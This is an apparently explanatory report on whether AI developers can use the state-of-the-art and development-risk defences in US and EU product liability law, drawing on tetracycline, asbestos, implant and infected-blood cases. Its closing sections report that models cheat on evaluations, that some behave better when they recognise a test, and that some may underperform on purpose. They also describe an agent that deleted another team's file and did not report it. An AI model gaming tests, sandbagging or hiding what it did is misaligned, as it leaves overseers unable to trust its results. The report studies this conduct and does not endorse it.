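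Two years later the same court largely changed its mind. The plaintiff in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), Carol Ann Feldman, had grey teeth. Both sides agreed that a tetracycline antibiotic had caused this. Her father, a doctor, said he had given her Declomycin, Lederle's version, several times between autumn 1960, when she was a baby, and the end of 1963. Lederle said that it had not known about the side effect when it distributed its product literature. The evidence had accumulated gradually:

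| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1956 | An article reports that tetracycline accumulates in the growing bones and teeth of mice |
| 1959 | Lederle launches Declomycin; a study of 50 children with cystic fibrosis on massive doses of tetracycline finds dark staining in 40 |
| October 1961 | An article describes harm to the developing teeth of young laboratory animals |
| November 1962 | Lederle proposes a warning for all its tetracyclines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
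| 1963 | Eight doctors complain that Declomycin is staining teeth |
| December 1963 | Lederle adds the warning to Declomycin's literature |

Feldman's expert thought Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert replied that the human cases reported before 1962 all involved cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses, and that only controlled studies could show whether Declomycin stained permanent teeth.

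The court held that juries should generally judge a warning by what the manufacturer knew, or should have known, when it distributed the product. Otherwise manufacturers would have to warn of dangers they could not have known about, and "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing." The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. A 2020 New Jersey asbestos ruling still cites *Beshada* as having rejected the defence.

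Lederle did not benefit much from the new rule. Like the court in *Borel*, the New Jersey court held the manufacturer to an expert's knowledge, and quoted a treatise saying that a manufacturer may have to test its product. It added that a manufacturer should know of reliable information from any reasonably available source, including complaints from doctors and customers. The court ordered a new trial because Lederle's letter to the FDA showed that the company knew of the danger by November 1962, yet it sold Declomycin without a warning for another year. The FDA had said there was almost no clinical evidence against Declomycin in particular, but the court was not persuaded that the company had to wait for the agency's approval.

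### California and Massachusetts

California adopted a similar rule in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976, alleged that he developed lung disease after working near people installing and removing asbestos insulation. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove the risk was known, or knowable from the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of the time. It reasoned that without this limit, a manufacturer would in effect insure everyone who used its products. The court later applied the same rule to prescription drugs.

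The California rule is still stricter than negligence when experts disagree. Suppose a manufacturer's own tests find no danger but other scientists' tests do. If the manufacturer reasonably trusted its own results, a negligence claim fails. Under strict liability, it should have warned users anyway, because the scientific community knew of the danger. An AI developer likewise could not rely on clean internal results if well-established outside research had found the fault. Justice Mosk, writing separately in *Anderson*, thought the distinction often made little practical difference, because both kinds of claim require proof that the defendant knew or should have known of the risk.

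*Anderson* applies only to warnings. Justice Broussard pointed out in a concurring opinion that the limits of scientific knowledge may be irrelevant to a claim that a product's design was less safe than consumers expect. He cited the example of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome after ordinary use of a tampon. The manufacturer asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it had no duty to warn of unknowable dangers, and an appeals court upheld the judge's refusal.

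Massachusetts changed its rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998). Florence Vassallo received silicone breast implants in 1977. By the time a surgeon removed them in 1993, one had ruptured, the other had pinholes, and she had permanent scarring. The manufacturer, Heyer-Schulte, had received 129 complaints of ruptured implants in 1976. That year it also learned of an animal study it had partly funded, which showed that gel from ruptured implants moved into the surrounding tissue. It still carried out few animal studies and no clinical ones.

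The jury found negligence, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict. The court also changed a separate warranty rule, which had presumed that manufacturers knew every risk of their products. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for failing to warn of a risk that was unforeseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could not have revealed. But it also quoted another Restatement comment, under which a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal." A manufacturer that learns of a risk after the sale must warn at least the buyers.

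The length and design of the tests can determine whether they were reasonable. Heyer-Schulte's gel passed toxicity tests lasting seven and thirty days but failed one lasting ninety days. If the company had stopped after thirty days, it would have seen only passing results. An AI developer that tests only short conversations could similarly miss problems that appear in longer ones.

The court agreed with the defendants that failing to test is not a separate ground for liability. A failure to test can support a claim about a product's design or warnings, but an earlier Massachusetts decision had held that the failure matters only if the test would have produced useful information.

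### Who has to prove that the risk was knowable?

In New Jersey the defendant must prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available. The *Feldman* court put the burden on the manufacturer mainly because it is the expert and put the product on the market for profit. In California the plaintiff has the burden of proof, as in an ordinary negligence case. European law has its own version of the defence, which the producer must prove.

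This difference could decide, for example, an AI case in which the developer has deleted the version of the model that harmed the user, and experts disagree about whether earlier testing would have revealed the fault. If the jury finds both views equally likely, the developer loses in New Jersey but wins in California. Courts have other ways to deal with destroyed evidence, but a developer that keeps its models and test records will be better able to prove that a danger was undiscoverable.

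Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make negligence easier to prove by adopting a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability. Under this proposal, which is not current law, a plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. This would help a family with no access to the developer's test records.

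A few states have rejected the majority rule. The Restatement's reporters listed Hawaii, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington in 1998, but Massachusetts adopted the majority rule in *Vassallo* later that year. Ausness cites a Washington decision in favour of the majority rule, and Montana and Wisconsin decisions against it. A developer with users throughout the country therefore cannot assume that the same defence will work in every state.

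### A harm that no published evaluation looked for

The asbestos, drug and implant cases suggest how a court might approach the epilepsy case if no one had published an evaluation of whether chatbots tell users to stop taking medicines.

The lack of a published evaluation would not make the risk unknowable. When the court in *Beshada* rejected the defence, it defined a danger as knowable if someone could have found it using the tests available at the time. Developers can already simulate users and write new test questions. The family would argue that an expert developer should have checked for dangerous medical advice without waiting for someone else to publish a benchmark.

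The developer would reply that a model can do countless harmful things and that reasonable testing cannot cover them all. The outcome would depend largely on how broadly the court described the risk. It is much easier to foresee that a chatbot will give dangerous medical advice than that, after three weeks of friendly conversation, it will tell users to stop taking epilepsy drugs. The usual test favours the family, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm and do not require it to have predicted every detail.

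The frequency of the behaviour also matters. Suppose the model gives this advice in one of every 100,000 long conversations. The chance that *n* independent test conversations will reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

With 10,000 test conversations, the chance of finding the harmful advice is about 10%, and with 300,000 it is about 95%. If each conversation costs $2 to simulate, the larger test costs $600,000. A court could consider that cost reasonable for a product with millions of users, but less so for a small research project. These figures also assume that the testers recognise the advice as harmful. If they check only for violent or sexual content, they may overlook a kindly message about giving up pills.

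The defence would become weaker after release. A developer that keeps conversation logs and receives complaints has much the same information as Lederle and Heyer-Schulte did. The defence might cover the first death but not one six months later, after several doctors had reported the problem. Standards can help establish when a risk became knowable. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts use them as evidence of what people knew at the time, although a standard published after the harm raises separate questions.

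Some dangers are unforeseeable. Suppose the chatbot's synthetic voice triggers seizures in people with a form of epilepsy that doctors have not yet identified. No researcher has suggested this could happen, and reasonable trials with volunteers would not have revealed it. Most states would accept the defence to a failure-to-warn claim, because the developer could not reasonably have known of the danger. In California, though, the victim might still win a design-defect claim, since an ordinary consumer does not expect a voice to cause seizures.

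A danger is not unknown merely because researchers cannot yet measure it. Suppose several research groups have shown that some models recognise safety tests and behave better during them, but nobody can reliably check whether a particular model does this. If a developer releases a model that passed its tests and the model later gives dangerous advice to real users, the developer could not say that the risk was unknown. *Feldman* suggests that a company may have to warn before anyone has conclusively proved the danger. The test quoted in the opinion is whether the data supported "a reasonable inference that the danger is likely to exist." A speculative essay probably would not meet that test, but repeated experiments on similar models might.

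The developer would have a better defence against a claim that it should have tested for the behaviour or designed it out. If no test could have detected the problem, more testing would not have helped, and if nobody knew how to train a safer model, the family could not point to a practical alternative. The developer could therefore lose the warning claim but win the testing and design claims. This would matter most to people who never used the product. A user might have stopped relying on the chatbot after reading a warning, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model would probably never have seen one. That victim might have to argue instead that it was careless to release the model while nobody could measure the danger.

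## When is an undiscoverable defect a defence in Europe?

Under the development-risk defence, European law's statutory version of the state-of-the-art defence, a producer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts have read the defence narrowly. In 2001 an English judge refused it to a blood service that could not tell which of its bags carried hepatitis C, because doctors already knew that some of them did. A developer that knows AI models sometimes behave well only during tests, but can't tell whether its own model does, may be in a similar position.

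No court is known to have applied the defence to an AI model. A new directive could change that. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

### The 1985 directive

A directive is a European law that each member state must write into its own national law. Work on the Product Liability Directive of 1985 began around 1970, after the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug for pregnant women caused severe birth defects. The directive made producers liable without proof of fault. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect in all the circumstances.

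The defence is in Article 7(e). Some governments feared that it would leave victims without protection, so the directive let each state exclude it. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation that studied the defence for the European Commission under a 2002 contract, found that producers' use of it was still rather limited.

The American defence mostly concerns warnings, whereas Article 7(e) can also defeat a claim about a product's design. But Article 7(e) is harder on producers in another respect, because it does not mention cost. In the epilepsy example from the previous section, an American jury might think $600,000 too much for a small research project to spend on finding the harmful advice. Article 7(e) protects a producer only if existing knowledge could not have revealed the defect, and here it could have. A court might still set some practical limit, for example if a test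 needed more computing power than anyone had.

### Britain's wording and the European Court's reading

Britain implemented the directive in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 but reworded the defence. Under section 4(1)(e), the defence depends on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a company could escape liability by showing that similar companies taking the usual precautions would also have missed the defect.

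The Commission's challenge led to the main ruling on the defence, the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The court held that Article 7(e) refers to scientific and technical knowledge in general, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge," rather than to the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry. The particular producer's actual knowledge is irrelevant, because the law presumes that the producer was informed. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. The court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means.

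Britain won the case anyway. No British court had yet interpreted section 4(1)(e), and the Act required courts to read it in line with the directive, so the Commission could not show that they would do otherwise.

Following industry custom therefore does almost nothing to help an AI developer establish this defence. In the epilepsy example, the university group's simulation method would defeat the defence if it was accessible, even though no company had adopted it.

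### Which research is accessible?

*The development risks defence*, by Hogan Lovells, describes an example from Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court. An American university publishes a study in an international English-language journal. An academic in Manchuria publishes similar research in Chinese, in a journal that circulates only within the region. Tesauro thought a producer should be expected to know about the American study but not the Manchurian one.

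A preprint, a paper that researchers post online before peer review, is much closer to the American study because anyone can find it and read it for free. The developer's better argument is that an unreviewed finding is not yet knowledge. Tesauro's opinion is against the developer here too, because he thought even one isolated expert warning could make a risk foreseeable. But the court did not expressly adopt that part of his opinion, and judges may hesitate to count every unreplicated preprint as knowledge. Even so, the European test covers more knowledge than California's, which is limited to what is generally recognised and prevailing.

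The Manchurian example is less convincing now than it was in 1997, when, as Hogan Lovells point out, digital search was still new. A Chinese paper that is online today is easy to find and translate, and a company that sells a model capable of translating it would struggle to argue that it was inaccessible. A thesis that exists only on paper in one provincial library might still count as inaccessible.

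According to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment*, Mr Justice Burton, the judge in the English blood case, took the Manchurian example to mean unpublished research that a company keeps inside its own laboratory. A developer would therefore not have to know what a rival had found and kept secret. But if the rival used only published methods, the developer could have found the defect the same way, and the defence would probably fail.

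The developer might also have found the fault itself and kept quiet. A court is unlikely to accept its plea that the fault was undiscoverable, even though the European Court's statement that a producer's actual knowledge is irrelevant would, read literally, allow that plea. The developer's own finding proves that discovery was possible, and the developer had access to that finding.

A producer also cannot rely on a lack of reported accidents. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), a twelve-year-old boy was attaching a sleeping bag to a pushchair when an elastic strap sprang back and its buckle hit him in the eye. Mothercare argued that nobody had reported such an accident by the time it sold the product. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence because a simple test would have revealed the danger.

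### The infected blood

The English case closest to the problem of testing AI models is the High Court's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products, usually during surgery or after childbirth. The part of the judgment reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* shows that they relied on strict liability and did not allege negligence. Their claims went back to 1 March 1988, when the Consumer Protection Act took effect.

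Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions sometimes transmitted a form of hepatitis caused by neither the A nor the B virus. Researchers did not identify the hepatitis C virus until the late 1980s, and British centres began screening all donations for it only in September 1991. For part of this period, the centres knew that some of their blood was infected but had no specific test to show which bags. Some other countries used indirect tests, such as measuring donors' liver enzymes, but these missed some infected donors and excluded some healthy ones.

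Burton first had to decide whether the blood was defective. He rejected the blood authority's argument that patients could not be entitled to expect the impossible. Doctors knew about the risk, but the public did not, and nobody had told patients to expect anything other than clean blood. It did not matter whether the authority could have avoided the infections, because asking that would bring fault back into a strict liability claim.

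The authority then relied on Article 7(e), arguing that the defence applied if the infection in the particular bag was undiscoverable. The claimants said the defence was no longer available once producers knew that bags could be infected, and Burton agreed. According to CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, he ruled that because the risk was known, it was irrelevant that nobody could detect the defect in individual products. A producer that knows of such a risk and still supplies the product must pay when the risk materialises. The defence can apply if the occasional bad item results from a problem nobody yet knows about, but only until the problem becomes known.

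The government did not appeal, so the ruling is the view of one trial judge. Lord Hunt, a health minister, told Parliament that an appeal could have clarified the future liability of health service bodies, but that ministers did not want to put the claimants through more uncertainty (Hansard (2001)).

Other trial judges have since rejected part of his reasoning. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about hip implants, they held that a court may consider whether a risk was avoidable when deciding whether a product is defective. Neither court decided its case on the development-risk defence. An AI developer in England may therefore do better to argue that its model was not defective, since nobody knew how to build a safer one, than to argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

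### The exploding bottle

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995. A reusable mineral-water bottle exploded and injured a nine-year-old girl. The likely cause was a hairline crack that the bottler's inspection had missed, and the bottler argued that no available technique could reliably find such cracks. The court rejected this defence because the industry already knew that reused bottles could crack and explode. It did not matter that the bottler could not identify the dangerous ones.

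The German court also held that the defence applies only to design defects, not to a single item that comes off the production line with a fault. Burton did not go that far. The difference probably matters little for AI, because a flaw in a model is usually present in every copy, so it looks like a design defect. The more serious problem for developers is that both courts excluded known dangers from the defence, even when nobody can find the danger in a particular item.

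### Is an AI model like a bag of blood?

The previous section described a model that passed its tests and then gave dangerous advice. Researchers knew at the time that some models behave better during tests, but they could not check whether a particular model did. Is this the same as the infected blood case?

The claimant has a good argument that the defence fails. The developer knew that models can have this fault and that its tests could miss it, but released the model anyway. It does not matter that nobody understands exactly how the fault arises, because doctors knew that transfusions were spreading hepatitis years before anyone had identified the virus. Like the blood authority, the developer is also better placed than the victim to insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers.

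The best reply is that the blood authority knew its own product was dangerous, whereas the developer knows only that other models have been. Suppose a blood service issues 100,000 bags a year and one in a hundred is infected. It knows that about 1,000 bags will be infected, but not which ones. Now suppose five of the twenty models that researchers have studied behave better during tests. That does not mean a new model has a 25% chance of doing so, because the five may have been trained differently. Either every copy of the new model has the tendency or none does. Nobody can discover whether the defect exists, which is almost the exact wording of Article 7(e).

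The defence would also protect almost nobody if general knowledge about a class of products were enough to defeat it. Every drug company knows that some new drugs have side effects that trials miss, so the defence would fail even in the obvious case for it, a new drug with an undetectable side effect.

This reply is convincing when the evidence comes from other companies' models, but much weaker when the developer's own earlier models had the same fault and the developer trained the new one the same way. The European Court took a related approach to defectiveness in a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers, holding that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. Successive models from one developer are not obviously a "series" in this sense, since each is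 trained separately, but a claimant could argue that they are.

The reply does not work at all for faults that every current model has. Developers know that their chatbots sometimes invent facts but can't tell in advance in which conversations, which is very close to knowing that some bags of blood are infected but not which ones. The developer would have to argue instead that users know chatbots make things up and so are not entitled to expect otherwise, whereas the claimants in Burton's case did not know about the risk in blood.

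### What the 2024 directive changes

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive, which defined products as movable goods and electricity and left the status of software uncertain. The new directive lists software as a product. It includes software that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business, but excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity.

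Only natural persons can claim, and they can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. A family could therefore sue over a chatbot's part in a suicide, but a company could not use the directive to recover its losses from a cyberattack. A developer can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

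Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a 2026 correction settled the start date, so the new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products released earlier. A model first released in November 2026 stays under the old law even if it harms someone in 2028, unless a later change is so large that a court treats the result as a new product.

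Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence but makes the producer account for a longer period. The producer must now prove that the defect was undiscoverable when it released the product "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control." Control includes the ability to supply updates. A company that runs a model on its own servers clearly has this ability. A company that posts the weights online can't make anyone install a new version, but it can still supply one, which may be enough to meet the definition.

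Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in February 2027 with a fault that no known method can detect. The model harms one user in January 2028. In March 2028 researchers publish a method that would detect the fault, but the developer doesn't use it. The model harms a second user in September 2028. Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge at the time of release counts, so the defence could cover both injuries. Under the new directive, the defence would probably fail against the second user's claim.

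The developer might argue that "or" lets it choose the release date. The directive's preamble suggests otherwise, because it refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge during the period of control. The first user could argue that this period includes March 2028, after the injury, although a court would more likely consider only what was discoverable before the harm. If the second user's reading is right, a developer that wants to keep the defence has to keep retesting its released models as evaluation methods improve.

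A producer can also normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. It can no longer do so if the defect was caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within its control.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Claimants in many European countries have had much less access to an opponent's documents than American plaintiffs have. The new directive narrows the gap. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would be useful when the evidence is thousands of pages of evaluation results.

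The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use. The mandatory safety rules could include those under the EU AI Act.

Another presumption seems especially relevant to AI. If the claimant has excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume it once the claimant shows it is likely. This would help most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact.

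In the epilepsy case, the woman's family could start with her chat logs, which contain the model's advice to stop taking her medicine. The logs should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order the developer to disclose its test records. If those records don't explain why the model gave this advice, the family could rely on the complexity presumption. The developer could try to rebut it, for example with evidence that she had stopped her medicine before the conversation. Otherwise, the developer would need to prove a defence such as Article 11(1)(e).

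### Which countries have adopted the new rules?

Several member states will miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for transposing the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that Hungary had finished, with a law adopted in December 2025 that keeps the defence but limits it for medicines. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October 2026 (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). The German rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Germany's previous act allowed the defence, while a separate, stricter statute covered medicines.

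Austria is further behind. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had consulted on a draft but not yet put a bill before parliament. In September, Baird (2026) listed Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as having made no known public progress.

When a state implements the directive late, victims face a problem because they can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite it. Someone injured by a newly released chatbot in Austria in January 2027 might therefore have to argue that software was already a product under the old Austrian act.

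The directive generally forbids states to set stricter or more lenient rules than its own, but it makes an exception for the development-risk defence. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Article 18 lets states keep these exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it on public-interest grounds and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

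If Luxembourg does not notify its general exclusion by the deadline, it may be able to bring back only narrower ones. A state could also use the procedure to exclude the defence for certain AI systems, which would make developers there liable for those systems' defects even if no evaluation could have found them.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has left the European Union and does not have to adopt the new directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies there, with section 4(1)(e) in its original wording. The European Court's 1997 ruling and Burton's judgment remain the main guides to that section, although the higher British courts may now depart from older European rulings. A developer could ask those courts to adopt the reading the Commission feared, which considers only what a comparable AI company might be expected to discover. This argument would matter only if the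 Act covered the developer's software, and the Act was written for physical goods and does not clearly apply to software supplied online.

The Law Commission, the public body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. The commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the Act "no longer fit for purpose," partly because of AI. According to Freshfields, the review was also to consider whether the defence needs amending for products that their makers can keep updating.

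The Law Commission published its provisional proposals on 8 October 2026. Its *Product liability* page says they would extend the Act to software and AI systems and add a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. They would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, and any new statute would come after that.

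Northern Ireland must implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, even though it is not in the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The same chatbot could then face different rules within the United Kingdom. If a new test revealed a fault a year after release, the developer might lose the defence in Belfast but could still argue in London that only knowledge at the time of supply counts.

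## How reliable are today's evaluation and interpretability methods?

American and European courts both ask what testing could have revealed. In late 2026, tests are much better at proving that a model can do something dangerous than at proving that it can't. One recorded answer may be enough to prove a dangerous capability, but to rule one out, testers would need to know their test's sensitivity (the share of real dangers it detects), which isn't known for any frontier model.

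Testing before release has also become harder, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write. The survey reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

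### Do the scores mean what they seem to mean?

A valid test measures what its users think it measures. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance because models produce inflated scores and test environments differ from the real world.

Cybersecurity tests provide the best evidence of inflated scores. In a typical test, the model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. A model can also get the flag by finding a published solution online, but a flag found that way is weak evidence that the model can hack.

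*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured cheating by giving 22 models the same 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and auditing all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed honestly only 26.1% of the time. Cheating made some models' scores up to five times too high. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions, so the results for any single model rest on very few attempts and are less reliable than the overall result.

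Earlier audits found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a figure of 0.3% from NIST, the US measurement agency, for attempts on the hacking benchmark Cybench. That figure is a share of all attempts, so it is not directly comparable with the new one, which is a share of passes. Measured the same way, the new figure is about 15%, still some fifty times higher. Different models and test conditions may explain part of the gap. Missed cases may also contribute, since NIST cautioned that its review tool could have overlooked some cheating.

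Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its hacking tests, all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

A model that cheats on a safety test by satisfying the grader without behaving safely looks less dangerous than it is. This is worse for the public than cheating on a capability test, which makes a model look more capable than it is and might lead its developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

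Testers usually look for cheating by reading transcripts or asking another AI model to read them, and both methods can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes planting known shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect whether a model takes one. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but it can't measure how often models find shortcuts that nobody planted.

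### How much models differ

On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) cheat on ordinary work. That benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

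The rates below come from the tracker and InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on it, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
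| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The benchmark is most useful for comparing models. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% could be. The percentages don't predict how often an agent will cheat in an office, because the 25 scenarios aren't a random sample of real work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

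Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. This spread makes it harder for a European claimant to argue that a court should treat one developer's successive models as a single series with a shared defect. The claimant would need evidence that the particular models shared the fault.

### What happens when models outgrow a test?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so its scores can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. The best-documented example is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the length of task that each AI model completes half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours.

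In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that its task suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. Soon afterwards, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

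METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at abilities relevant to AI research and development, and that those abilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tests also take a lot of expert time. Timing five experts on one 30-hour task takes 150 hours of work before any model attempts it.

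Many important abilities also involve tasks whose results a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. They found none of the designs useful, but rated those by the newest models much higher than those by models from a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

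Two outside analysts have checked how far the time horizon depends on its assumptions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

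An expert witness could therefore say with some confidence that models were improving quickly, but with much less confidence exactly what one model could do on the day of its release, which is the evidence a negligence case usually needs.

Performance on real work is lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from benchmarks with internal data from two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to reconstruct the projections from a different capability index. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

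### Has the developer seen everything the model can do?

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers wrote poor prompts, allowed too little computing power or left out a tool that a determined user would add. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and not every company promises it in its safety framework. Even with thorough elicitation, an evaluation shows only the minimum a model can do, and testers have no agreed way to establish the maximum.

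A model might also underperform on purpose. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. This is better evidence than a score alone, but it depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reaches its answers and on the company answering truthfully. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

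Every kind of behavioural evidence is weaker when a model recognises that it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the survey by Bengio and colleagues, reports that some models now behave differently when they recognise a test. In early December 2026, the *AI safety* page of the news site AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that OpenAI had found its newer models increasingly doing this. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the model can recognise those too.

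### What do 3,000 clean trials prove?

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no harmful output. If the true rate of harmful output is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.1%.

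The clean result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 10,000 harmful outputs in 10 million similar conversations. To lower the upper limit to 10, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials, which would cost $6 million at the earlier epilepsy example's price of $2 a conversation.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the trials as independent and representative of real use. Testers often write a small number of scenarios and generate many variations of each. If the 3,000 conversations are 100 rewordings of each of 30 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the developer has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit then rises to 9.5%, or 950,000 harmful outputs in 10 million conversations.

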